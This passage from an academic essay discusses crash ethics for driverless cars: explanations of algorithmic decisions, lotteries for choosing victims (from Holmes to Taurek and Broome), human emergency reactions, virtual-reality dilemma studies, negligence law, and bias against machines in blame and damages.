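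A third option is a contract with a deposit that protects the company exactly as well as a refusal does. This is as good as refusing on the first view and much better on the second. But a program that contains only the first view ranks the two options equally, so it may refuse her anyway.

Cox argues that judges who are uncertain in this way, and who respond to it rationally, often can't give an explanation that matches how they decided either, and she doesn't conclude that humans should decide instead. But I think her criticism also weakens the claim that accuracy is enough. A program can correctly predict that CK is unlikely to pay without settling whether that risk justifies refusing her a phone, just as accurate survival estimates didn't settle which aim the liver score should serve. Somebody at the agency or the operator made that judgement. The public can reasonably ask them to defend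 it, but that doesn't give CK a right to hear how she got her own score.

### When the victim can't appeal

CK spent years challenging her refusal, and an operator can still offer her a contract, whereas the girl in Lin's example has about a second and nobody can reverse the outcome. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, observes that people usually challenge such systems only after their release, and that dangerous settings don't always allow an immediate challenge.

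The argument from planning therefore hardly applies to a crash. Someone could truthfully tell the girl's parents that the car would have missed her if she had been standing half a metre to the left, but knowing this wouldn't help them. The argument from contesting applies a little better, because an injured pedestrian, or the family of one who was killed, can sue, and German law lets them demand some of the car's data for this purpose. They may get compensation and may force the manufacturer to change the rule for other people. The view that accuracy and appeal rights are enough is also harder to defend here, because an appeal can't save the victim, so nearly all the protection has to come from accuracy.

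The argument from power is stronger for a crash than for a credit refusal. A pedestrian didn't choose the car and can't take her business elsewhere. She can object to the rule it follows only before the crash, and for that she needs a public justification of the whole system, as Pamuk recommends. Better sensors wouldn't remove this need. Cox imagines a car that knows almost exactly how much harm each option would do to everyone, and points out that she might still not know whether she wanted it to turn. Article 86 won't provide this justification, because it covers only decisions about individuals that involve Annex III systems, and the AI Act leaves car approval mostly to separate vehicle-safety law.

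Respect also seems to matter more after a crash than it did in CK's case. When someone dies suddenly, we think the authorities should tell the family how it happened, even if nobody was at fault and there are no grounds to sue. The family of the passenger in Millar's tunnel could claim the same explanation from the manufacturer, even if they agreed that the car was right to hit the wall.

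## Letting chance decide who is hit

Suppose the grandmother's family ask why the car hit her and not the girl, and the manufacturer truthfully answers that the program chose at random. That answer gives no reason that concerns her. Lin objects that such a car chooses between lives "without any deliberation at all", although there may be reasons to prefer one of them. This suggests that the car is worse than a startled driver, who also doesn't deliberate but has the excuse of instinct.

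Whether that follows depends on how the car's choice came to be random. Suppose one manufacturer's engineers never considered what the program should do when two paths have the same score. The car takes whichever path it happened to compute first, which depends on noise in its sensors. Nobody chose this method or knows the odds, and the manufacturer can't give a reason for the method or the result. The choice is therefore arbitrary, and the objection fully applies.

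A rival manufacturer spends a year on the same question. It concludes that neither victim has a stronger claim to be spared, publishes its argument, and programs a draw with equal odds. Its car doesn't deliberate either, but its designers considered, as Lin wants, whether there is a good reason to prefer one person. A critic who thinks the girl's extra years should count can read the argument and attack it. This lottery is openly reasoned, though it may be the wrong policy if the critic is right.

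Lin's charge of premeditation is also harder to press against the rival's car, because an equal draw targets nobody.

A bystander who saw one crash couldn't tell the two cars apart, since any single result is consistent with a fair draw. So the rival has to let people check. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021, *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*) think software has an advantage over people here. Someone who tosses a coin in private can toss it again if she dislikes the result, and she would need a witness, such as a notary, to prove that she hadn't. A program can record the draw, and outsiders can inspect its code.

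### Lots in a lifeboat

In 1842, an American court had to consider the use of lotteries to decide who lives and who dies. The ship William Brown had hit an iceberg 250 miles from land on its way from Liverpool to Philadelphia. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the crew and about half of the passengers got into two boats, and the larger one was overloaded and leaking. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rough sea, the crew threw sixteen passengers overboard to lighten it, but no crew members. A passing ship rescued the rest the next morning. Alexander Holmes was the only one of these sailors the authorities could find in Philadelphia, and they tried him for manslaughter.

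In *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Henry Baldwin instructed the jury that sailors take on dangers of the sea that passengers don't. The boat had to keep enough sailors to handle it, but the other sailors had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense. Among people in equal positions, Baldwin thought the choice of whom to sacrifice should be made by lot. He knew of no method "so consonant both to humanity and to justice", because lots guard against partiality and prevent a fight in which everyone might die. He made an exception for peril so sudden that it leaves "no moment for deliberation".

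Holmes's lawyers said that nobody could cast lots at midnight in a sinking boat. They also claimed that the crew had followed a more humane principle than chance by sparing the women and not separating husbands from wives. This second argument is close to Lin's objection, since it assumes there were reasons to prefer some people that a lottery would have ignored. The jury convicted Holmes after about sixteen hours but asked for mercy, and Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine.

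Baldwin's exception does not excuse people who knew a disaster was coming and had time to draw lots, even if the final disaster is sudden. This limit seems to apply to a crash that is over in a second, because carmakers can expect that some of their cars will have to hit somebody, and a program can make a draw in far less than a second. Unlike the people in the lifeboat, carmakers don't know who will be involved. That is a real difference, but they can program a draw without knowing any names.

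Somebody still has to decide who takes part in the draw. A coin toss between the passenger and the child in Millar's tunnel would treat the two as equals. But under the German commission's rule, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't, which would seem to exclude the child from the draw. The passenger could answer that she is like the William Brown's passengers, because she paid other people to carry her safely, and that the designers, who aren't in the car, are like the sailors.

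### Equal chances and weighted ones

Baldwin was thinking of people drawing lots for individual places. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek argued for a coin toss even between groups of different sizes. As Lawlor (2006) describes the case in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, you have a limited supply of a drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin.

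His reason is that no one among the six stands to lose more than one life. David's death would be as bad for him as any of the other deaths would be for the person who died, so equal concern for each of them seems to call for an equal chance. As Bradley describes it, the principle Taurek seems to rely on is to give each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. That chance is one half, because giving the five a higher chance would leave David with a lower one. Philosophers disagree about whether Taurek thought you have to toss the coin or only that tossing it is a good way to express equal concern.

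One complaint about the coin is that David's odds would be the same against one person as against five, so the other four make no difference. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed a different draw in *The individualist lottery* (2004). You spin a wheel with an equal section for each of the six people. You save the person whose section comes up, and then anyone else you can save without sacrificing that person. If it is one of the five, she needs only a fifth of the drug, so the other four live too. David's chance of being saved is 1/6, and each of the others has a chance of 5/6. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, and nobody has to claim that five deaths are worse than one.

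In *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011), Robert Huseby argues that defences of the wheel are implausible once we set aside its tendency to produce better results, and that nonconsequentialists should toss a coin if they have to use one or the other. David might agree. The wheel reduces his chance from a half to a sixth because there are more people on the other side, and it won't matter much to him that nobody added them up.

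John Broome's argument for lotteries rests on fairness, not numbers. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) explains it and applies it to software. Broome says a person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she get it, perhaps because she needs or deserves it. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. If a hospital simply gives it to one of them, the other still has her claim and can complain that the hospital overrode it. A lottery gives each patient a chance of getting the kidney, which Broome regards as a kind of substitute for the kidney itself.

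Broome extends this to unequal claims by proposing a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds. If equal claims call for equal chances, he argues, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to get no chance at all. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose chances of survival with the kidney are 51 and 49 per cent. A program that ranks patients would always give the kidney to the first, whereas a lottery weighted by these figures would give it to the second 49 times in 100.

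The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that some claims are too unequal for a weighted lottery. If one person will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, the lottery would occasionally save the finger, and Hooker thinks that would be very unfair to the person who died. Jain and colleagues accept this objection, and would meet the strongest claims directly, leave out the weakest, and hold a lottery among the rest.

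A weighted lottery answers part of Lin's objection, because its odds can reflect reasons that play no part in a coin toss. If designers thought the girl's claim was twice as strong as the grandmother's, the car would spare the girl two times out of three. But the designers would have to defend that figure, and the grandmother could object to age-based odds for the same reason she could object to an age-based rule. The German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics would presumably rule out both.

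### How many lives a lottery costs

Suppose one pedestrian is on one side of the road and five are on the other, and the car must hit one side and will kill everyone there. A fair coin gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 expected deaths. A lottery weighted by numbers has the same odds as Timmermann's wheel, so it gives 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 = 5/3 expected deaths. If the car spares the five without leaving it to chance, one person dies.

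For one person against a group of n, the coin gives (n + 1)/2 expected deaths and the weighted lottery gives 2n/(n + 1):

| People in the larger group | Fair coin | Lottery weighted by numbers | Always spare the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1 |

The expected number of extra deaths from tossing a coin, rather than saving the larger group, rises without limit as that group grows. Sanders tests Taurek's view with one person against ten billion, where a coin toss would lead to about five billion deaths on average. With a weighted lottery for one person against n, the expected number of extra deaths is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always less than one, because the chance of losing the larger group shrinks as the group grows. The lottery would still put ten billion people at a minute risk to give one person a minute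 chance, which is hard to defend. Lawlor takes the middle position that numbers matter but we need not always save the greater number. Someone who agrees could allow a lottery for one against two and refuse it for one against ten billion.

Taurek would reject these totals because he denies that deaths suffered by different people can be added up. But the German commission's vaccination argument, which is about one person's chances at a time, also counts against the coin. If you are equally likely to be any of the six pedestrians, your chance of surviving is 5/6 under a policy of sparing the five, 13/18 under the weighted lottery, and 1/2 under the coin. So for your own sake, you would want the car to spare the five.

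The argument is weaker for people who are usually alone, such as the woman who cycles to work. Let a be the share of these crashes in which you would be the single pedestrian. Your chance of surviving is 1 − a if cars always spare the five, 5/6 − 2a/3 with the weighted lottery, and 1/2 with the coin. All three are equal when a is 1/2. Above that, both lotteries give you a better chance than always sparing the five, and the coin gives you the best. A lottery would give the cyclist some chance of surviving, whereas she has none if cars always spare the larger group. But it would lower other people's chances, and designers who wanted to protect her would probably do better to make cars pass cyclists more slowly.

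In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) explains a more general argument against lotteries from decision theory. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the values of the options it might pick, so it can't be higher than the value of the best one. By this argument, choosing at random is rational only if the options are equally good. Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss.

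The argument assumes that the way an outcome is chosen doesn't affect how good it is. Broome would deny this, since he thinks that a person who loses a fair draw has had something that a person who never had a chance did not. The argument also assumes that the choice of method doesn't change the situation, which is often false on the road because people may respond to a rule once they know it.

In Lin's example of two motorcyclists, suppose a rider whom the car hits has a 40 per cent chance of dying with a helmet and an 80 per cent chance without one. If the car always hits the rider with the helmet, that rider's risk is 40 per cent and the other's is zero, so a rider is safer in such a crash without a helmet. If the car tosses a coin, the risks are 20 and 40 per cent, and the helmet again halves a rider's risk. The coin raises expected deaths per crash from 0.4 to 0.6, which is a large increase.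 But such crashes are rare and helmets also protect riders in ordinary accidents, so even a small increase in helmet use could offset the extra deaths.

### One person against one

In the case of the girl and the grandmother, one person dies whichever way the car swerves, so tossing a coin doesn't increase the number of deaths, though it may increase the years of life lost. If the girl would otherwise live another 75 years and the grandmother another 9, a coin toss loses 42 years on average, while always sparing the girl loses 9. The extra 33 years count against the coin toss only if designers may consider age.

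Icard points out, though, that under decision theory any way of choosing between equally good options is acceptable, random or not. A manufacturer could program its cars to swerve right whenever the scores are equal. But where people drive on the right, the pavement is usually on that side, so the rule would tend to put pedestrians at risk instead of people in oncoming vehicles. A draw with equal odds can't have that bias. The manufacturer could also explain to the grandmother's family that she had the same chance as the girl.

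### What people choose when they can leave it to chance

Bodenschatz and colleagues wanted to know how many people would use a lottery if they had the option. In a laboratory, they gave students at a German university a tedious task that earned them €8.70 each on average. One student in each group of four then had to decide who would lose their earnings. She could take the money from one particular group member, take it from the other two, or let the computer choose between these outcomes with equal odds.

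When the choice was only hypothetical, 34.6 per cent of the 52 deciders let the computer choose at random. When real people lost real money, 46 per cent of 50 deciders did so, almost as many as the 48 per cent who took the money from one person. The difference between 18 people out of 52 and 23 out of 50 could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that people turn to chance more often when the harm is real. It is more certain that a large minority preferred the lottery, even though they could have made sure that only one person lost out.

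People who chose the lottery may have wanted to avoid responsibility, or to avoid finding out what they had done. The researchers ruled out the second explanation by telling deciders in advance that they would learn the result. To test the first, they asked 72 other students to divide 100 points for morality among three people, each of whom had chosen a different option. Half gave the most points to the person who used the lottery, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to the person who took one student's earnings. The average scores were almost the same, at 45.1 and 43.6. The researchers conclude that moral considerations led people to use the lottery. That is plausible, but the raters were not the deciders, who could have chosen the lottery to avoid blame even if the raters admired it as fair.

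In an online survey, the team asked Americans about lives instead of money. An empty driverless car had to kill either one pedestrian or two, and 30.6 per cent of 389 respondents wanted it to choose at random, which raises the expected deaths from 1 to 1.5. Another 372 people read about a hospital program that could send a specialist to only one of two patients with Covid-19. One was 50 years old with a 75 per cent chance of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85 per cent chance. A lottery was the choice of 51.1 per cent. One patient was younger and the other was more likely to survive, and many respondents seem to have used chance because they couldn't rank them. The studies had 935 participants in total, but only the 50 with real money at stake could harm anyone. The team also didn't ask people to imagine that they were among the possible victims.

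Robohub's earlier *Autonomous car poll* (2014) is much weaker evidence, though it appears to show even more support for chance. It asked readers which of Lin's motorcyclists a car should hit, and the organisers reported that almost half wanted random chance to decide. But only 3 per cent had chosen a random number generator, while 45 per cent had said that the car should brake and do nothing else. Braking isn't a lottery, because nobody sets the odds, and a reader could prefer it simply because it slows the car down. The respondents were readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, and the organisers don't say how many there were.

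Another 30 per cent of the readers thought that the car shouldn't be able to detect helmets at all. Robohub quotes a magazine article in which Lin suggests that it may be safer for a company not to collect such information, because it might be liable if it had information that could have saved a life and decided not to use it. The helmet lottery could create this liability, because the car detects the helmets and then chooses at random whom to hit. The readers weren't consistent about ignoring information. When the poll asked for a general rule, 52 per cent wanted the car to minimise overall harm, which would require it to know as much as possible about everyone involved.

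### One arbitrary rule in many places

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that a single choice for which nobody can give a reason usually wrongs nobody, even though it seems bad in itself. Suppose a manager interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. Her rule is silly and probably makes her miss good employees. But a rejected applicant could complain on that ground only if she owed it to him to pursue her own interests efficiently, and people don't owe each other that. If she had promised to use other criteria, or if the rule were a way of excluding people by race, the wrong would be the broken promise or the discrimination.

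Machine learning produces rules like this by accident. Creel and Hellman describe a program that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by detecting snow, because photographers often take pictures of wolves in winter. Another program seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans, but it had learned to recognise the word "portable", which ambulance scanners stamped on their images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. A hiring program could just as easily learn to reject everyone from a certain college because the few graduates in its data had happened to do badly.

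If most companies use that program, the graduates have nowhere else to apply, as with a credit score that every phone operator buys. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies on the Fortune list use the same supplier of hiring software. Creel and Hellman think that shutting a person out of most jobs or loans is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. A rule that serves the companies' purposes has some justification, but it may not be enough for so much harm. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make the systems less uniform, which is also easier than finding every arbitrary rule inside them. One of their suggestions is to train several programs of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision.

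Suppose 100 people with equal claims apply to four employers, and each employer has 25 interviews to offer. If all four use the same ranking, the same 25 people get every interview and 75 get none. If each employer holds its own lottery, the total number of interviews stays the same, but each applicant's chance of getting none is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.32, so about 32 people get none.

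Real applicants don't have equal claims, so Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. With 80 applicants and 20 places, the 10 highest-ranked would get places directly and the next 20 would enter a weighted draw for the other 10. In one set of simulations, such a lottery lowered the average quality of the people selected by about 2 per cent. With at least three employers, it also reduced the share of applicants rejected by all of them by more than 20 per cent.

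The team also tested lotteries on Swiss records of unemployed people, simulating an agency that must decide who gets help finding work. Each method aimed to pick people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. In one version, the researchers trained eleven models on different samples of the data. People selected by all eleven got a place, and those selected by only some entered a draw, with better odds the more models had selected them. With one type of model, the draw decided about a third of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3 to 64.1 per cent. When the models disagree about someone, a decision without a draw already depends partly on which model the agency happened to use, so the draw only makes that chance explicit.

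Human decision-makers are inconsistent too, and two judges often disagree about the same case. Jain and colleagues don't think this inconsistency can replace a lottery as a way of spreading mistakes around, because people's biases tend to send the bad outcomes to the same groups, and nothing matches each person's odds to their claims. They also wouldn't hold lotteries in criminal trials, because defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals and each is owed a judgement on the evidence.

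Creel and Hellman's argument concerns an applicant who is rejected again and again, but it also applies to cars if we count repeated risks instead of repeated losses. A pedestrian can die only once, but she can bear the same extra risk every day. If a manufacturer programs its cars to swerve right whenever the options are evenly balanced, each car that passes a woman walking to work on that side adds to her risk, though she has done nothing except use the pavement. In a thousand such dilemmas, the rule would send every car to the right, while a random draw would send about five hundred each way.

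## A human driver with one second to act

Lin compares the car with a startled driver, whom we excuse because she has no time to think. Studies of emergencies support his point about time, since a second is barely long enough for a driver to start turning the wheel. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises tests from 1977 in which people had to steer round an obstacle at 60 km/h. Their eyes took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to respond, their hands took another 0.3 to 0.4, and the manoeuvre began about 0.1 seconds later. The total is 0.8 to 1 second, during which the car travels 13 to 17 metres.

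A driver spends part of this time choosing what to do. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives the figures that experts use when a court asks whether a driver could have avoided a crash. On average, a driver needs 0.45 seconds to recognise that she must act and pick an action, such as braking or steering, and nearly all drivers need between 0.22 and 0.58. An intuition might form in that time, but it is hard to believe that anybody compares two pedestrians, so much of what drivers do must be closer to reflex.

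### Braking, swerving and doing nothing

Most drivers about to hit the vehicle ahead brake without steering. Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, studied 286 crashes and near-crashes of this kind, recorded by an American project that filmed more than 3,000 people on their ordinary journeys. The driver only braked in 255 of these and also steered in the other 31. There was a feasible way out to the side in 180 cases, so at least 149 drivers didn't take one that was available. Fewer than half of the 286 glanced around for one.

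Only eight of these events ended in a collision, so braking was usually enough. But a sample of almost entirely near-crashes can't show how often braking fails. *Crashing Left vs. Right* covers actual crashes from the same project, including 96 cars that were hit on the left side or struck something with it. Of those 96 drivers, a third braked until they skidded, 26 per cent braked and steered right, and 26 per cent did nothing. About a fifth of these crashes involved animals, so the figures may not carry over to pedestrians. An analysis of American police data put the share of drivers who take no avoiding action much higher, at 68 per cent. Sarkar and colleagues distrust that figure because such records depend on witnesses and skid marks and often list the driver's response as unknown.

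The response also varies with the hazard. In the simulator study *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, drivers braked in 216 of 250 cases when a car ran a red light, and accelerated or did nothing in the rest. *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* reports that 80 to 94 per cent of drivers braked effectively for pedestrians, but only 46 to 71 per cent did for other vehicles. The threshold for effective braking was low: pressing the brake by more than 5 per cent of its maximum. *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes* (Riexinger and Gabler, 2018) used data recorders in the cars and found that steering is the most common response when a car is leaving the road.

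Drivers who do steer often steer badly. In track tests, NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that drivers can turn the wheel too far. *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* reviews evidence that many drivers brake when steering might work better, and that those who swerve tend to do so in the direction the obstacle is moving. If a child runs from left to right, a driver who swerves will therefore tend to swerve right, towards where the child is heading.

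In an emergency, human drivers typically brake in a straight line. That is often sensible, but in Lin's case of the girl and the grandmother, a car that doesn't swerve kills both. If braking can't stop the car in time, an ordinary driver would probably cause the worst of the three outcomes without having chosen between the victims.

### Crash dilemmas in virtual reality

Researchers can't stage such crashes on real roads, so some use virtual reality. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a simulated car on a suburban road. An obstacle emerged from fog in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The driver couldn't brake and used the arrow keys to choose a lane. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. Each person did nine trials with four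 seconds to decide and nine with one second.

The researchers found that a simple model predicted most of the choices. It gives each obstacle a value v, and apart from small adjustments for the lanes, the chance that a driver spares A and hits B is

1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

When people had four seconds to decide, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5 per cent chance that she spares the boy. The model predicted 91.6 per cent of choices at four seconds but only 80.8 per cent at one second, when the spread of values was also half as wide. If the difference between the boy and the man also halved, the boy's chance would fall to 58 per cent.

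Hardly anyone would hit something on purpose when the other lane is clear, so the trials with an empty lane show how much of this is error. Drivers hit the obstacle in 2.8 per cent of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12 per cent when they had one. They changed lanes more often when they had less time, so they hadn't simply frozen.

Sütfeld and colleagues couldn't tell whether time pressure changed what people valued or only caused them to make mistakes. A rough calculation suggests it was mostly mistakes. A driver who loses track and picks a lane at random will still choose the empty one half the time, so the 12 per cent error rate at one second implies that about 24 per cent of the choices were guesses. The same reasoning gives about 6 per cent at four seconds. Adding the extra guesses to the four-second results would lower the model's success rate from 91.6 to about 83.5 per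 cent, which would account for most of the drop to the 80.8 per cent seen at one second. But there were only about a hundred empty-lane trials at each speed, so a few more or fewer mistakes would change this estimate a lot.

In a later experiment with people of different ages and sexes, drivers spared children in about 90 per cent of cases and elderly people in about 10 per cent (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019, *How does the method change what we measure?*). A 1.2-second limit weakened the preference for the young, but a four-second limit made no clear difference compared with unlimited time. Again, the researchers couldn't tell whether drivers' values had changed or they had made mistakes, such as taking an old man for a younger one.

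*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, includes a study of 32 drivers who had two seconds to react to five pedestrians. When the other path was empty, only 62.5 per cent avoided the five, so more than a third hit people they could have missed without harming anyone. When the only other path would kill one pedestrian, 43 per cent took it. If about 62 per cent of drivers can make the manoeuvre in time, the 43 per cent who steered towards one person may be about two-thirds of those who were able to. The groups were too small for a reliable estimate, but the empty-path result shows that we can't infer drivers' moral preferences from whom they hit when they have so little time.

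Results differ when the controls are simpler. In another experiment, people riding on a virtual trolley had 2.5 seconds to pick a track, and they saved the larger group in 96 per cent of trials. About two seconds seems to be enough time to tell a group of ten from one person, but not always enough to steer a car around the group.

Some psychologists think that slow reasoning favours saving the greater number, so they would expect people to do this less often under time pressure. Some studies have found this effect, including one that compared people given eight seconds to decide with people given three minutes. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment set on a mountain road, in which people with five seconds to decide chose to sacrifice themselves to save a pedestrian more often than people with thirty. These results are hard to apply to crashes because even the fast groups had several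 times as long as a real driver has.

### What a simulated crash leaves out

The drivers in Sütfeld's experiment knew that a choice was coming, and a rising tone signalled how much time was left. Real drivers get no such warning, so their error rate is probably higher than 12 per cent. But real drivers can brake, and most do, whereas the experiment removed that option to force a choice. The 2019 finding that drivers spared children about 90 per cent of the time also comes from people who had to pick a victim, and real drivers seldom make that choice.

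Nobody in a simulator can get hurt or go to prison, and this may matter a great deal to how people choose. In one experiment on the footbridge case, 10 per cent of participants said in a survey that they would push the man, but 63 per cent pushed him in virtual reality. Choices could shift again between virtual reality and a real road, and researchers can't ethically run an experiment to find out.

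Sütfeld and colleagues wanted cars to follow models of human choices made in the same kind of situation. In a commentary on their paper, Keeling (2017) objected to this way of deciding how manufacturers should program cars. The approach has a difficulty even if the simulation is perfect, because a car that copied people's one-second choices would copy their slips. Designers would have to use the four-second choices instead, and the car would then no longer copy what drivers do in emergencies. Sütfeld and colleagues also conclude that an algorithm's decision can be preferable to a person's when time is very short, which fits their data better.

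### What the law forgives

People seldom blame a driver, morally or legally, for a bad choice made in a split second. Under the sudden emergency doctrine in American law, someone who faces an unexpected danger with no time to think only has to act as a reasonable person might in the same emergency, even if a calmer person would have made a better choice.

In Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co. (1941), a New York court applied the emergency doctrine to a taxi driver. An armed robber fleeing his victim got into the taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver soon braked hard and jumped out while the taxi was still moving. It ran onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children, who sued the taxi company. The judge dismissed the case because the law doesn't expect a man at gunpoint to show the judgement of someone who has time to think. The driver chose to jump, so the doctrine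 covers frightened, hurried choices as well as reflexes.

The doctrine doesn't protect a driver whose own carelessness created the emergency, or who should have seen it coming. That could exclude a lot of drivers. Of the 286 drivers in Sarkar's study, 190 were doing something besides driving, and 126 were looking away when the gap to the vehicle ahead became dangerous. Not every distraction is careless, but a driver who is reading a message when the traffic stops can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Some American states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction about emergencies, since the ordinary test of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

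### A better act or a less blameworthy person?

A person has an excuse when they did something wrong but don't deserve blame for it, as when someone breaks a car window during an epileptic seizure. Someone who breaks the window to rescue a baby has a justification instead, because the act wasn't wrong.

Lack of time works more like the seizure. Having only two seconds didn't make it better for drivers to hit five virtual pedestrians when the other path was empty. A driver who did this on a real road would later wish she had steered away, and the families of the dead would have lost just as much as if she'd had a minute to think. We excuse her because we couldn't have expected her to do better.

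Negligence law somewhat blurs the difference between whether an act was wrong and whether the person is to blame for it. The judge in Cordas found that the taxi driver hadn't been careless, not that he had been careless but should be forgiven. That finding concerns how much we can demand of a frightened man, and one can accept it while thinking that it would have been better to stop the taxi before jumping out. German law separates the two questions more clearly, since a driver's act can be unlawful even if she isn't culpable.

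Someone could object, on the perspectivist view of reasons, that what is right depends on what a person knows at the time. A driver who sees only a shape ahead and steers away from it may have acted rightly, even if she then hits somebody she hadn't seen. This is plausible, but if the car's sensors also registered only a shape, then its swerve was right on the same grounds.

So if a driver and a car make the same unreasoned swerve with the same information, the car's swerve is no worse. The difference is whom we can blame. Nobody blames the car, but its designers had months to prepare, which is the sound part of Lin's argument about premeditation. The driver could also have prepared, by slowing down near the school or putting her phone away, and the emergency doctrine doesn't excuse her if she didn't. Even quick reactions may depend partly on what came before. In one of the virtual-reality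 studies, researchers prompted some participants to feel protective, as a parent would, and these participants hit the child less often than others did when they had to decide fast.

A fair comparison therefore compares the driver's reflex with the car's computation, and her conduct before the emergency with the designers' conduct before the car went on sale. Designers who tested their car thoroughly but failed to foresee a crash may deserve less blame than a driver who was texting, while designers who never considered the problem may deserve more than a careful driver who panicked. Neither comparison shows that machines are worse in general.

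### The same harm from a machine

Many people think it is worse for a machine to make these choices. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), told 242 people in the United States and Canada that driving sometimes involves decisions of life and death. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. Participants rated the human's role more acceptable, at 4.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.80 for the program's.

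In further experiments on medical and military decisions, participants were averse to machines making the decision even when they knew that it had turned out well. Bigman and Gray trace this aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to giving advice made it more acceptable. Greater expertise also helped, but only if the researchers drew special attention to it.

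If this is the reason, it is a weak objection to a machine that replaces a reflex, because in the half-second before she brakes, a driver isn't using her capacity to reason or sympathise either. The participants read about "decisions" without learning how little time the human would have, so they may have pictured someone weighing the options. It would be interesting to know how they would have rated the human driver after watching people hit five pedestrians when the next lane was empty.

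The experiment also covered who should decide, which is a different question from who is to blame after an accident. For *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 judges in the United States and Canada about blame. Each judge read a short case in which a taxi hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the car's sensors. The judges who read about a driverless taxi were also told that such cars have about as many accidents as cars with drivers.

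In the first study, the pedestrian was partly at fault because she was jaywalking and glancing at her phone. The judges assigned 52 per cent of the fault to the taxi when it drove itself, and 43 per cent when a person drove it. In the states concerned, a pedestrian who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. Under that rule, 67 per cent of the judges would have awarded her something if the taxi was driverless, but only 51 per cent if it had a driver.

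In the second study, the pedestrian was blameless and the taxi company had accepted full liability, so the judges had only to decide how much to award for her pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the driverless taxi and $256,000 against the one with a driver. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case. The clearest difference was that 6 per cent of judges awarded nothing against the driverless taxi, compared with 13 per cent against the human-driven one. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure.

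People sometimes blame a human driver as much as a machine, or more. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe several experiments in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that crashed, and participants often blamed the person more. In another experiment, participants blamed a driverless car and a human driver equally for a fatal accident, but praised the car more for getting a sick passenger to hospital. The judges also distinguished between human drivers, assigning 39 per cent of the fault to a driver called Brad and 47 per cent to one called Bonnie. Bonnie's figure was not reliably different from the 52 per cent assigned to the driverless taxi.

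### A harmful bias or a real difference?

The law professor Andrew Keane Woods thinks attitudes like these are a prejudice that mainly harms people. In *Robophobia* (2022), he argues that we tolerate enormous risks from one another and almost none from machines, so we often choose a person over a machine that does the job better. He acknowledges that algorithms can discriminate or fail, but points out that people do too, and says the important question is whether the machine improves on what we have now. If a city bans driverless taxis after one death while human drivers kill more people per mile, the ban makes its residents less safe.

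The opposing view is that people blame machines more because the people behind them had more control. Rachlinski and Wistrich call their results a bias, but they also suggest this defence. A human driver can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, whereas a driverless car's mistake may result from engineers' failure to test it properly. In the glare case, the company could have tested its cars near mirrored buildings before putting them into service. It can also correct the problem in every taxi it owns, whereas blaming one dazzled driver does little to improve the next one. The judges could therefore reasonably assign the driverless taxi a somewhat larger share of the fault.

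This defence doesn't work for the damages. Liability was already settled in that study, and compensation is supposed to depend on the injury, a pedestrian's concussion, which was the same in both versions. Some judges may have used the award to punish the company, which would be a misuse of compensation. Some may have imagined that the driverless taxi was going faster because it hadn't braked, but that wasn't in the facts they read. Woods's explanation is more convincing here, although the equal medians suggest that the bias is modest.

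How we use the judgement also matters. Greater responsibility is a good reason to make a company pay for more of the harm its cars cause, but a poor reason to keep a safer car off the road. A city can raise the company's liability without banning its cars. Higher liability could price the safer cars out of the market, as Woods might fear. But if a company paid 52 per cent of the damages in each such accident, its human-driven rival paid 43 per cent, and the injuries cost the same, the company would pay less in total as long as its cars had at least 18 per cent fewer accidents.

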